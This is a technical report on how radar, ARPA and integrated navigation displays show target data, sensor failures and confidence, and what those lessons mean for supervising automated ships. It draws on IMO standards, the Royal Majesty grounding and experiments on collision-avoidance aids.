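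According to Marine Link's *Misuse of ARPA Causes Close Call* (2008), the officers had run several trials before they crossed. They were using the tool conscientiously, which is more worrying than neglect because a precise-looking prediction can make people confident in a plan they can't check.

Some ARPAs can display predicted areas of danger, which *Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPA)*, a chapter of a US radar manual, lists as an alternative to vectors. Each area is a shape on the screen around the place where own ship could come too close to a target, and the officer looks for a course that avoids all of them. The display resembles the red fence that Procee and colleagues later imagined.

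### What appears always, on selection and as an alarm

The 2004 standard doesn't put everything on the screen at once. Its main requirements for target information fall into four groups.

| When it appears | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| All the time | Range scale; vector mode, time and stabilization; settings of the gain and clutter controls |
| Once the radar tracks a target | A symbol and a vector |
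| When the officer selects a target | Source of the data, range, bearing, CPA, TCPA, true course, true speed |
| As an alarm | CPA and TCPA both below the set limits; a tracked target lost; a new target in a zone the officer has marked |

The first row lists settings rather than information about other ships. They are always displayed because the officer needs them to read everything else correctly. An echo halfway to the edge of the screen is 3 miles away on one range scale and 12 on another. A long vector may mean that a ship is fast or that the vector time is set long. Turning up the clutter control to remove the echoes of waves can also remove the echo of a small boat. An automated navigation system should likewise show its supervisor, without being asked, any fact that changes the meaning of the whole display.

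The 1995 IMO standard listed six items to display for a selected target. The present list has the same six plus the source of the data. In 1995 tracked targets came from radar, but by 2004 they could come from radar or AIS, and the source was added to the list. This information about the system became worth displaying once there was more than one possible source. For the same reason, a collision avoidance system that adds cameras and laser scanners will need to show more about sources than a radar does.

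The 1995 standard also allowed for limited display space. If the display shows data for several targets together, it may show fewer values for each, but only in whole pairs: range with bearing, CPA with TCPA, or course with speed. This is presumably because the paired values need to be read together. For example, a CPA of 0.2 miles is more urgent with four minutes to go than with forty.

Under the 2004 standard, AIS targets appear in roughly three levels of detail. A "sleeping" target is a bare symbol that shows where a vessel is and which way it points. Activating it adds a vector and, if available, an indication of turning. Selecting it displays the vessel's figures, and the display must mark any that are missing, since an officer could misread a blank. A large ship's radar must handle 200 sleeping targets but only 40 activated ones. Officers can filter the sleeping targets to reduce clutter,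 provided the screen shows that a filter is on.

Alarms interrupt the officer, so IMO requires a clear indication of what caused each one. The officer sets the limits for the CPA alarm. With limits of 1 mile and 20 minutes, the target in the example, whose TCPA is 28 minutes, would set off the alarm only after about eight minutes, when it is 5.7 miles away. "Dangerous" on an ARPA screen therefore means only that a target has come within limits that an officer set, perhaps on an earlier watch and in different waters.

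If heavy rain hides a tracked ship from the radar, its symbol could disappear, and the officer could mistake the empty patch of screen for clear water. The radar must therefore raise a lost-target alarm and mark the ship's last position. The officer can switch this alarm off for AIS targets, but the screen must then show that it is off. The alarm does not cover vessels that the radar never tracked, such as the wooden fishing boat in the earlier example, which neither radar nor AIS picked up.

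What radar and ARPA show depends largely on the targets, filters and limits the officer chooses. The Nautical Institute's *WATCHOUT Radar errors led to collision* describes a cruise ship that hit a container vessel in congested waters. The cruise ship's radar and ARPA were poorly set up, and they displayed so much information as the ships closed that it confused the officer on watch.

### What ARPA leaves to the manual

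The operating instructions must explain the limits and delays of tracking, the principles behind the trial manoeuvre and suitable settings for different weather, but the screen does not have to show any of this. The 1981 IMO training requirements cover much of the same material, beginning with the risks of relying too heavily on ARPA.

Most of this division follows the rough test from the start of the report, which keeps a fact off the screen if it can't change during a watch. The typical lag after a target turns is a property of the equipment, so an officer can learn it ashore. Target swap, in which the tracker attaches one target's track to another target's echo, is harder to classify. If a ferry overtakes a tug very closely, the track that began on the ferry may continue on the tug, and an officer who selected the ferry will then read the tug's course, speed and CPA under the ferry's symbol.

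*Usage of ATA*, from the manual of another tracking radar, states that the equipment can usually separate two targets that are 0.03 to 0.05 nautical miles (roughly 55 to 90 metres) apart. If they are closer, it may treat them as one, swap them or lose one. Rain, waves and nearby land can cause the same errors. The equipment also drops a target after six scans in a row without an echo. Turning up the gain helps it keep tracking weak echoes, but too much gain makes it track noise and raise false alarms.

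The software probably can't report a swap, because it would correct any swap it could recognise. It can report conditions that make a swap likely, such as two tracks coming within 60 metres of each other. With a mark beside both tracks, the officer would know to check them again once the vessels separate. This warning has to be on the screen, because the manual can only explain that swaps happen. The 2004 standard states only that the design should minimise swaps.

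Officers can check for such errors by having the radar plot a target's past positions as dots at equal intervals of time, a check the 1981 training requirements recommend. A ship on a steady course leaves an evenly spaced line. A kink means the target has turned or something has gone wrong with the track. Officers can spot a kink without understanding the software, which is useful in any display of a machine's reliability.

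### Prediction without advice

ARPA shows the officer what will happen if no vessel changes course or speed, or if own ship makes a manoeuvre the officer proposes. It never recommends a manoeuvre. The *Trial Maneuver* page tells the user to enter different courses and speeds "until a dangerous situation is resolved", and the user must judge when that is.

People can disagree about whether a passing distance is safe even when they have the figures in front of them. CHIRP, a programme that publishes confidential reports by seafarers, describes such a case in *A Crossing Situation*. A passenger ship had to give way to a container ship and was due to cross about 2 miles ahead of it, with a closest point of approach (CPA) of about 1 mile. The passenger ship's bridge team considered that safe, but the officer on the container ship didn't, and eventually turned through a full circle to let the passenger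 ship pass. Software that gives way automatically must have a threshold for a safe CPA built in, and its supervisor may well have a different one in mind.

The straight-line assumption is a more serious limit. MAIB investigated a collision between the yacht *Wahkuna* and the container ship *P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci*. The yacht was due to pass about 0.8 miles ahead of the ship. Its skipper misjudged the radar picture, thought the ship was passing 1.5 miles ahead, and took the engine out of gear, which put the two vessels on a collision course. The ship's ARPA now showed a CPA of 0.2 miles, and the master was concerned and confused. ARPA had updated its prediction correctly, but it could show only that the yacht's movement had changed, not what the skipper was trying to do.

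Hockey, Healey and colleagues (2003), in *Cognitive Demands of Collision Avoidance in Simulated Ship Control*, studied how hard collision avoidance is for the person at the radar. Operators steered set courses on a PC-based radar simulator in 100 six-minute trials with varying traffic and collision threat. They followed standard navigation rules and had two aids, target acquisition and a test manoeuvre. The researchers recorded how operators used the aids, how heavy they felt the workload was, and how well they did on a second task at the same time. Performance on a second task tends to suffer when the main task takes more attention.

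Collision threat affected all three measures. The effect was clearest in the emergency trials, in which another vessel created the threat by breaking the rules and the demands on the operator rose markedly as the trial went on. The researchers contrast these with encounters that needed only a standard change of course. When operators couldn't tell what the other vessel would do, they had to watch it more closely and delay their own manoeuvre. The study compared kinds of traffic, not radars with and without the aids, so it can't show how much the aids helped. Its results suggest that operators' work is hardest when straight-line predictions of another vessel's movement are least reliable.

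ARPA is a good model for how an automated ship should show traffic, but it offers no model for explaining decisions because it makes none. Its most useful contribution is probably the trial manoeuvre, which shows the passing distance for every tracked target after a turn, in a form that navigators already learn. Van de Merwe's four-step scheme had no separate place for this distance. A collision avoidance system could present its own plan in the same way and let the supervisor try a different course beside it.

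An automated system would have to change ARPA's display in two ways. ARPA shows detailed figures only for targets the officer selects, which suits someone who has been following the traffic all along. A supervisor who has just turned to the screen may not know which target to select, so the system should bring up the one that prompted the manoeuvre. The system should also show how it predicts the other ship will move, next to the predicted passing distance, because the supervisor can't judge that distance otherwise. ARPA doesn't need to show this because it always assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed, which a manual can state once. More capable software might predict that one target will give way and another will hold its course, and those predictions can change from minute to minute.

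## Sensor status: what works, what has failed and what has replaced it

Every figure on an ARPA display depends on equipment elsewhere on the ship. The ARPA calculates a target's true course, for instance, from radar echoes, own ship's heading from the gyrocompass and own ship's speed from the log. A collision avoidance system depends on even more equipment, and its supervisor needs to see when any of that equipment fails.

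The obvious display, a light beside each sensor's name that is green for working and red for failed, is ambiguous. A green light beside "GPS" could stand for several facts about the ship's position.

| Fact | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where does this position come from? | GPS receiver 1 |
| Validity | Has the receiver marked it as usable? | Yes |
| Integrity | Does an independent source agree? | Yes, receiver 2 is within 40 metres |
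| Fallback | What has replaced a failed source, and what is missing as a result? | Nothing has failed |

Each of these four facts can change without the others. A working receiver can compute a wrong position from false signals, and only a comparison with another source will expose the error. A receiver can also fail without affecting the voyage because a second one takes over. The displayed position is then as good as before, but there is nothing left to check it against. A supervisor can't tell these cases apart from a single light. In 1995 a cruise ship ran aground after all four facts had changed without any change on its main display.

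### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. The following evening, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs what happened.

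The ship took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable, which ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, separated at a connector. The receiver lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position and its measured heading and speed. It did not correct for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The error reached 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average drift of only half a knot.

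The receiver signalled the change in four ways:

- It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm.
- It displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen, meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning.
- It marked the position data it sent to the autopilot as invalid.
- It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm.

None of these signals reached anyone. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, so they probably didn't hear the chirp. The installer had connected nothing to the switch. The letters stayed on the screen through nine watches, and all the watch officers testified that they had not seen them, although they knew what the letters meant. They plotted the ship's position every hour from the receiver's coordinates, so they apparently read the numbers but overlooked the letters on the same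 screen.

The invalid mark failed because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the body that sets the data format, Raytheon designed the receiver on the assumption that other equipment would check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, didn't program it to check the mark because it expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or a position that had stopped changing. The receiver also kept labelling its data as GPS while it was using dead reckoning, because the format had no standard way for this kind of receiver to report that.

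The autopilot did make one check, comparing the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and sounding a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. This usually worked, because an ordinary GPS fault made the position jump. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, both positions came from the same calculation and continued to agree as the ship drifted away from them.

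The position on the console still appeared to be valid and to come from GPS. The only automatic check in operation could not detect the error, and nothing showed that a fallback was running.

The ship had an independent source of position in Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land. It showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The autopilot could use only one of the ship's two receivers at a time and did not compare them. The chief officer testified to comparing their positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding them about a mile apart. By then the real difference must have been many miles, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

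The officers also had evidence from outside the system. The chief officer saw a radar echo where the electronic map showed the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck and happened to appear at about the expected time and place. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master it had been sighted, later explaining that the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing. The depth alarm could have given perhaps 40 minutes' warning, but it was still on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3. At the back of the bridge, an automatic log was recording courses of 197 and 000 degrees from the GPS data while the ship steered about 336.

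The investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's inaction, and poor training and design, so a better status display alone might not have saved the ship. But they concluded that an alarm the officers had to silence would have alerted them to the antenna problem soon after they left Bermuda.

### What a radar does when an input fails

IMO's 2004 radar standard specifies a fallback for each important input. When any sensor in use fails, the radar must raise an alarm and then permanently indicate the failed input on the screen. The last column of this table is inferred from what each input supplies.

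| Failed input | What the radar does instead | What the officer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Switches to an unstabilized head-up picture within one minute | True bearings, and a picture that holds still when own ship turns |
| Speed through the water | Accepts a speed entered by hand and indicates this | Automatic updates when the speed changes |
| Course and speed over the ground | Can use course and speed through the water | The effect of the current |
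| Radar echoes | Shows targets from AIS data | Any vessel that is not transmitting AIS |
| AIS | Shows radar echoes and tracked targets | Names, ship types and other reported details |

With a working compass, the radar can keep north at the top of the screen, so a ship to the north-east stays at the upper right whichever way own ship turns. When the heading is lost, the radar shows an unstabilized head-up picture, in which the top of the screen is wherever the bow points. If own ship then turns 30 degrees to starboard, every echo swings 30 degrees to the left. The radar has to indicate that the officer can measure only relative bearings, which are angles from the bow.

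The same failure can also make some automatic removal of wave echoes dangerous, because the processing depends on a stabilized picture and might remove real targets without one. The standard requires such processing to switch off within the same minute. An automated ship will have many more functions that depend on one another, so when a sensor fails, the supervisor needs to know which functions have stopped as well as which sensor has failed.

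A frozen picture is worse than a blank one because it looks normal. In the earlier crossing example, the two ships approach each other at 17 knots, so a screen frozen for five minutes would show the target 1.4 miles farther away than it was. The standard therefore requires a way to alert the officer to a "picture freeze", and it prohibits displaying a frozen radar picture when the radar signal fails.

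An empty screen may also mean either that no ships are near or that the radar has become too weak to detect them. The standard requires an indication, even with no targets in view, that the radar is working at its best. It also requires a way to detect a significant drop in performance compared with a calibration made at installation. Even a radar in perfect condition may have a blind sector, because the installer can set it not to transmit in certain directions. The status of this setting must be available too.

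Cameras need similar checks. A camera with salt on its lens can keep sending valid images in which the software finds no boats. The system could test whether the software can still find something that should be visible, such as the horizon or the ship's own bow. This would catch a dirty lens in daylight, but it wouldn't prove that the camera could pick out a small wooden boat among waves.

### Yellow for doubtful data, red for invalid data

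IMO's *Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information on Shipborne Navigational Displays* (2004) requires all navigational displays on the bridge to indicate the source and validity of information and, where possible, its integrity. A display that uses colour must mark low-integrity information in yellow and invalid information in red. It may also express the problem as a figure, such as a percentage.

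An officer might keep using a yellow position with caution while looking for another way to confirm it, but a red position is unusable. If the *Royal Majesty*'s console had followed this rule and read the receiver's mark, it would have shown the ship's position in red from the first afternoon.

However, the standard also uses steady red for an alarm that an officer has acknowledged. A red depth reading could therefore mean that the water is dangerously shallow or that the depth sounder has failed, and these call for very different responses. The standard reduces the problem by requiring a second feature, such as shape or size, alongside colour. A word beside the number, such as "invalid", would be even clearer.

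The colours are still current, because IMO's *Amendments to the Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information* (2019) changed only the paragraphs on layout, wording and icons. The amended version applies to radars, electronic charts and integrated navigation systems installed since January 2024, and to other navigational displays installed since July 2025.

### Comparing independent sources

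An integrated navigation system (INS) is bridge equipment that combines data from radar, charts, position receivers and other sources. One of its central jobs is to check a position before a display can mark it yellow. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007), which covers systems installed since January 2011, sets out three kinds of check.

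When checking the ship's own speed, for example, the INS first tests whether the reading is valid, which would catch data that the speed log has marked as bad. It then tests whether the value is plausible. A reading of 400 knots for a cargo ship fails this test, but a reading of 14 knots passes even if the ship is doing 12. To catch that error, the INS compares the reading with speed from an independent source, such as a GPS receiver, allowing for the current. The standard calls this integrity monitoring and requires data from at least two independent sensors or sources, if available.

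The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm shows why sensors used to check each other should be independent. A second GPS receiver helps if a cable breaks, but both receivers may compute the same wrong position from false satellite signals. A radar range to a charted headland would be a better check on that error. The standard requires the INS to indicate which sensors it has selected for integrity monitoring. This is useful because the supervisor can then tell whether a position was checked against radar or only against another GPS receiver, which the word "checked" alone would not show.

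The INS must give a warning if a check fails or if it can't make one, and the two cases should have different messages. If two compasses differ by 10 degrees, at least one is wrong, and the supervisor has to find out which before relying on either. If one compass has stopped, the other may still be accurate, but there is nothing left to compare it with. "Compasses disagree" and "only one compass, unchecked" would take up little more room than a general integrity warning.

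Under the standard, automatic control should not use the data in either case. A person may still use an unconfirmed heading with care. This rule is demanding for an automated ship, because losing a spare sensor can disable a function even though the main sensor still works. A supervisor who sees only that the main compass is working would not understand why automatic steering had become unavailable.

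If the sensors can't supply what automatic control needs, the standard calls for dead reckoning to fill the gap as far as practicable. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver used the same fallback, which is reasonable for a short time because a ship steering by dead reckoning is safer than one that suddenly stops steering. The important difference is that an INS must permanently indicate both the failed input and the fallback it has activated. The rules also resemble the measures the NTSB had urged the US Coast Guard to propose to the IMO, which included independent position receivers, comparisons between them, warnings of invalid data and, during design, an analysis of possible failures.

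Under the IMO standard, a sensor failure must not cause sudden changes in the commands to the ship. This protects the ship, but without a sudden swing of the bow to alert the supervisor, the failure is harder to notice. The smoother the changeover, the more the supervisor depends on the display to notice it. After a fallback, the operator must confirm the return to normal operation. This is a sensible precaution with a loose cable like the *Royal Majesty*'s, which briefly worked again before it failed for good.

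The most useful requirement for a supervisor is that, when the system can no longer perform all its functions, the display must be clear enough for the bridge team to understand "the nature of the failure and its consequences". The message "forward camera failed" gives only the nature of the failure. Adding "small boats ahead may go undetected" gives the consequence, so the supervisor can respond by slowing down or posting a lookout.

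Designers can prepare such messages in advance because the standard already requires a failure analysis and a manual describing possible failures and their effects. A supervisor watching several ships won't have time to consult the manual, so the screen should summarize the effects.

### When radar and AIS disagree about a vessel

Comparing sources is harder for other ships than for own ship. Radar and AIS often detect the same vessel, which would appear as two symbols on the screen if the two were not matched. The IMO radar standard therefore provides for association, in which the software treats an AIS report and a radar track as one vessel if they are close enough in, for example, position and motion. The software then displays the AIS symbol and data by default, but the officer can choose the radar data instead.

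If the AIS and radar data later become "sufficiently different", the software splits them into two targets, one from each source. The standard specifies that "No alarm should be raised" when this happens, but gives no reason.

There are good arguments for not alerting the officer when association fails. It can fail for harmless reasons. The radar echo may come from any part of a 200-metre hull, and the radar track lags when the ship turns, so a pair may drift apart for a minute and then rejoin even when nothing is wrong. In a busy strait, an alarm each time would soon be intolerable. A split may also correct an earlier mistake, if the software had combined two vessels passing close together. Both symbols also stay on the screen, where either can set off a collision alarm, so the officer loses no information about where a ship might be.

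But the officer is not alerted when radar and AIS stop agreeing about a target. An INS would have to give a warning if its sources disagreed in the same way about own ship's position. The IMO standard for these systems lists "mutual monitoring" of radar and AIS as a purpose of association, yet it applies the radar standard, including its rule against an alarm. An officer who looks away while a target splits may look back and see two ships, with nothing to suggest that one of them may not exist.

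The pattern of splits can also reveal which source is wrong. Radar measures a target's position relative to own ship. AIS reports the target's latitude and longitude, which the display converts to a relative position using own ship's position. If own ship's GPS position is half a mile too far east, every AIS symbol will appear half a mile west of its echo. One split suggests a problem with that vessel's AIS or radar track, but if many targets split at once in the same direction, own ship's position is probably wrong. Ships did not carry AIS when the *Royal Majesty* grounded. If they had, its officers would have seen AIS symbols 17 miles from the matching echoes, provided they set the radar to a long enough range.

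The choice matters more when software selects the manoeuvre. An officer can look out of the window and see one ship. Software that treats the two symbols as two ships may try to avoid both, which is usually cautious but could rule out the only safe water in a narrow channel. Software that discards one symbol may discard the one that marks the real ship. In either case, the supervisor needs to know about the disagreement to judge the plan.

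IMO was probably right to rule out an alarm for every split, but a supervised system should still show that one has happened. It could do so silently with a thin line joining the two symbols, marked with the time they separated. This seems compatible with the rule, which prohibits only an alarm. An alert would be justified if several pairs split at once, or if the choice between the two positions would change own ship's manoeuvre. The rule may not allow such an alert for radar, so regulators would have to decide whether to permit it on automated ships.

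The default symbol also causes difficulty because it may be the same for a vessel that both radar and AIS have confirmed and one that only AIS reports. On a radar screen, the officer can look for an echo under the symbol. A simplified display ashore may have no echoes, so it would need to mark which targets have only one source. An officer can already check the source by selecting the target, but a supervisor would benefit from seeing it without selecting each target.

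### Constant status or exceptions only

An automated ship might have a dozen sensors. Showing all four facts about each would put 48 items on the screen, and almost all of them would be normal at any given time. The alternative is to show only exceptions. The IMO display standard allows this for the status of information, since it does not require an indication for the normal state and makes green optional.

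The *Royal Majesty* is evidence against relying on either method alone. The letters "SOL" and "DR" were displayed constantly, but nobody noticed them for 33 hours. The position alarm reported only exceptions, and it never sounded. Earlier GPS faults had usually set it off, so the officers had come to treat its silence as proof that the GPS was working. The NTSB, borrowing a term from Wiener and Curry, calls this a "primary/backup inversion" because the officers relied on the alarm, which was the backup, and stopped checking the letters, which were the primary indication. The investigators found the same pattern in an airliner that crashed on take-off near Detroit in 1987. Its crew had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the position of the flaps themselves.

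This is evidence from only one accident, in which both methods were badly carried out. The letters were tiny and in another part of the bridge, and the alarm had no independent source. Showing the position in large red type on the main console might well have worked. But both methods also have general weaknesses. People stop noticing a display that hardly ever changes, and a system that reports only exceptions looks the same whether everything is working or its fault detection has failed.

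A good design can show most sensors only when something is wrong with them, if it also shows that the checks are still running. One line such as "12 sensors working, last checked 02:14" could replace most of the 48 items, with the full table available on request. The line should turn yellow if the time stops advancing. IMO's INS standard similarly requires a warning when the part of the system that handles alerts loses contact with the sensors.

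Some facts should still be visible all the time. The IMO standard requires information to appear with its source and status, which matters most for the data used to steer the ship. For example, the display should always show, beside the coordinates, that the position comes from GPS receiver 1 and that radar has confirmed it. Supervisors already read the coordinates, but they may miss the words beside them, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* missed the letters beside theirs. Any change in those words therefore also needs a change of colour and a sound.

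A failure indication should remain until someone fixes the fault, even if the supervisor has silenced the alarm. The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* chirped during the first watch of the voyage, so officers who came on duty later could not have heard it. A new supervisor should be able to see at a glance what has failed, what has replaced it and how long ago that happened. The time is especially important with dead reckoning, because the error usually grows. With half a knot of drift, a position is about 150 metres out after ten minutes and 6 nautical miles out after twelve hours.

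A supervisor ashore also depends on the link to the ship, which can fail. If it drops, the last picture may stay on the screen with every sensor still shown as green. The display therefore has to work out the picture's age from a clock in the control room, because a time sent from the ship would stop updating along with everything else.

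## Confidence: how sure the system is

Confidence is the system's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It is separate from sensor status, because a sensor can pass every status check and still give a rough answer. A working radar that has tracked a ship for one minute can give only an approximate course, and a working camera may not capture enough detail to tell a fishing boat from a yacht. A supervisor who sees only "confidence 80%" can't tell which of at least four things the figure refers to.

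| Confidence in | Invented example | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement | The target is 4 miles away, give or take 75 metres | Noise in the echo |
| A classification | The target is a fishing vessel, 80% | A yacht could look the same |
| A prediction | The target will pass 0.5 to 1.3 miles away, 95% | The target may turn |
| A recommendation | A 12-degree turn to starboard is the best manoeuvre, 70% | Another turn may be better |

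Confidence can be high in one row and low in another. For example, the software may be able to estimate a ship's position to within a few metres but be unable to predict whether the ship is about to turn.

Confidence also differs from integrity, which comes from comparing independent sources. The system can compute its confidence from a single source, so a GPS unit receiving false signals may estimate its error at 10 metres when its position is off by 2 miles. Conversely, two rough measurements may confirm each other and still leave the position uncertain by half a mile.

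### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose the software labels 100 targets as fishing vessels, each with 80% confidence. If 80 of them are fishing vessels, the figure is calibrated. If only 60 are, the software is overconfident, and a supervisor who trusts the figure will see twice as many mistakes as expected. If 95 are, the software is underconfident, and the supervisor will waste time checking correct labels.

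To be useful, a confidence figure has to be calibrated and also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If 30% of the vessels in an area are fishing vessels, software that gives every vessel a 30% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated, but the supervisor can't use its figures to distinguish the fishing vessels from the others.

Confidence scores can pass this second test without being calibrated. *Reliability-aware short-term roll prediction for unmanned surface vehicles via multi-task learning* (2026) grouped forecasts of a vessel's rolling by their confidence scores and found that the average error fell as confidence rose. The paper calls this good calibration, but it shows only that the scores rank the forecasts in the right order, not that forecasts scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

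A supervisor can't check calibration from one encounter, because even a well-calibrated system will be wrong about one time in five when it reports 80% confidence. The evidence has to come from many cases similar to the present one.

### How accurate ARPA's figures are

ARPA's errors have had published limits for decades. IMO's 2004 radar standard requires the following accuracy 95% of the time on ships capable of up to 30 knots. Where the table gives two limits, the larger applies.

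| Figure | After 1 minute of steady tracking | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Relative course | 11 degrees | 3 degrees |
| Relative speed | 1.5 knots or 10% | 0.8 knots or 1% |
| CPA | 1.0 nautical mile | 0.3 nautical miles |
| TCPA | No limit | 0.5 minutes |
| True course | No limit | 5 degrees |
| True speed | No limit | 0.5 knots or 1% |

Accuracy may be much worse just after acquisition or while either ship is manoeuvring.

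None of this has to appear beside the CPA. IMO doesn't include accuracy in the data that the radar must display for a selected radar target, and puts it in the operating instructions instead. For AIS targets, the radar must at least display the position with "its quality".

The margin of error missing from the display can be larger than the closest point of approach (CPA) itself. If a target is heading straight for own ship, an error in its relative course shifts the CPA by the range multiplied by the sine of the error. At 8 miles, a 3-degree error shifts it by 8 × 0.052, or about 0.4 miles. If the display shows a CPA of 0.52 miles at that range, an error of 3 degrees either way means the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 miles, so the second decimal place is meaningless and the first is doubtful.

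The next table applies the same calculation to the earlier crossing encounter, in which the two ships close at 17 knots.

| Range (nautical miles) | Time to closest approach (minutes) | Shift in CPA from a 3-degree error (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 21 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.10 |

At 8 miles, the 3-degree error exceeds the standard's separate 0.3-mile limit on CPA error, so a radar that meets both limits must be accurate to somewhat better than 3 degrees at that range. Even 0.3 miles is a large error if the supervisor is deciding whether a CPA of 0.5 miles is enough.

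The margin of error shrinks as the ships approach, but so does the time left to act. The system should show this margin on the screen because it changes so much during a watch.

### Showing the passing distance as a range

"CPA 0.1 to 0.9 miles" shows uncertainty that "CPA 0.52 miles" does not, but it still doesn't show on which side the target will pass. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed version of the CPA that does. Suppose a target is due to pass 0.2 miles ahead, with a possible error of 0.4 miles. The signed range runs from 0.6 miles ahead to 0.2 miles astern. The ordinary CPA would give "0 to 0.6", which doesn't show that the target might pass astern. The supervisor needs to know this because a turn that widens the gap if the target passes ahead narrows it if the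 target passes astern.

Leaving out the sign also makes a collision course look safer than it is. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) derives this effect for aircraft. Position errors give the signed distance a bell-curve distribution, and removing the sign folds the negative half onto the positive half. On a true collision course, the CPA is zero, so an error in either direction increases the displayed value. If course errors at 8 miles follow a bell curve with 95% within 3 degrees, the displayed CPA on such a course averages about 0.17 miles.

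Separate ranges for the CPA and TCPA also lose the relationship between the two figures, as Dietrich and colleagues demonstrate mathematically. With "CPA 0.1 to 0.9 miles, TCPA 20 to 30 minutes", the supervisor can't tell whether the closest pass would come early or late. The researchers instead use the set of own-ship velocities that could lead to a collision, given the uncertainty. A display could draw this set as a region of courses and speeds to avoid, which would grow when the data were poor.

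A single collision probability, though it looks simpler, can fall because the data got worse. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) explains the problem for satellites. For ships, suppose the best estimate is a direct hit, and two ships collide if they pass within 0.05 miles of each other. If the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.1 miles, the computed probability of collision is 38%. If the radar data gets worse and the standard deviation rises to 0.5 miles, the probability drops to 8%, because the possible miss distances are now spread over a wider range. A supervisor would probably think the danger had decreased.

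All these calculations assume that the other ship holds its course. *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data* (Schöller, 2026) describes models trained to predict a range of future positions from AIS records of ships in confined waters. The models also used maps of past traffic in the area, which helped them predict movements that a ship's own track did not suggest. A model like this might learn that ferries turn at a particular buoy, but it is much less likely to predict a mistake like the one the *Wahkuna*'s skipper made.

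### An aid that displayed its confidence

*When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) tested whether people avoid collisions better when an automated aid displays its confidence. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) gives a fuller account of the same experiment, with new analyses.

Fifty-six psychology students took part online. In each of 40 short scenarios, they steered a ship past one other vessel. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn. Participants then had 8 seconds to pause the scenario and choose their own manoeuvre, and afterwards received a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules. They knew the aid was imperfect. It recommended a turn in 32 scenarios, and the direction was wrong in eight of them.

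Half the participants also saw a percentage showing Caskade's confidence that its recommendation was the best manoeuvre. The researchers made Caskade less confident, and more often wrong, when going left and going right were almost equally good.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Displayed confidence | Recommendations that were correct | How often both groups followed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
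| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Difficult | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Showing the confidence percentage made no significant difference. Participants who saw it followed 75.3% of the turn recommendations, and those who didn't followed 72.2%. Their passing distances and trust in the aid were also similar. When Caskade was wrong, participants who saw the percentage followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't. That gap could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that seeing the percentage helped participants catch mistakes.

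The researchers had expected people to rely on the aid more when the problem was hard, but people relied on it less. They infer that participants learned from their scores that Caskade made more mistakes on hard problems, and so trusted it less. If so, the group without the percentage had already learned much of what they would have learned from seeing it. The researchers also suggest that people may have been overconfident in their own judgement.

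The confidence figures may be another reason. Higher confidence did go with higher accuracy, but the figures were poorly calibrated. Displayed confidence varied by only 15 percentage points, while accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%. Someone who saw "76%" had no way of knowing that recommendations at that level were always correct.

The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit for navigators. The participants were students with one ship to avoid, and the statistical test favoured "no difference" by only about three to one. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that showing the predicted outcome of each manoeuvre, or comparing the passing distances, might work better than a confidence figure.

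Explaining the aid beforehand may also do more to get people to follow its correct recommendations. In a companion experiment, 72 students learned in advance that Caskade took the collision rules into account. They followed 61% of its correct left-turn recommendations, which went against the usual rule, compared with 48% in an earlier study. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier aid ignored the rules, so the aid changed as well as the explanation.

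### When people use confidence but decide no better

Better-calibrated confidence also did not improve decisions in a larger experiment. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant the aid would be right 90% and 60% of the time, which matched its actual accuracy.

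The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. They did change how willing students were to agree with the aid, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. When the aid was highly confident, students accepted 91% of its correct advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the correct advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice.

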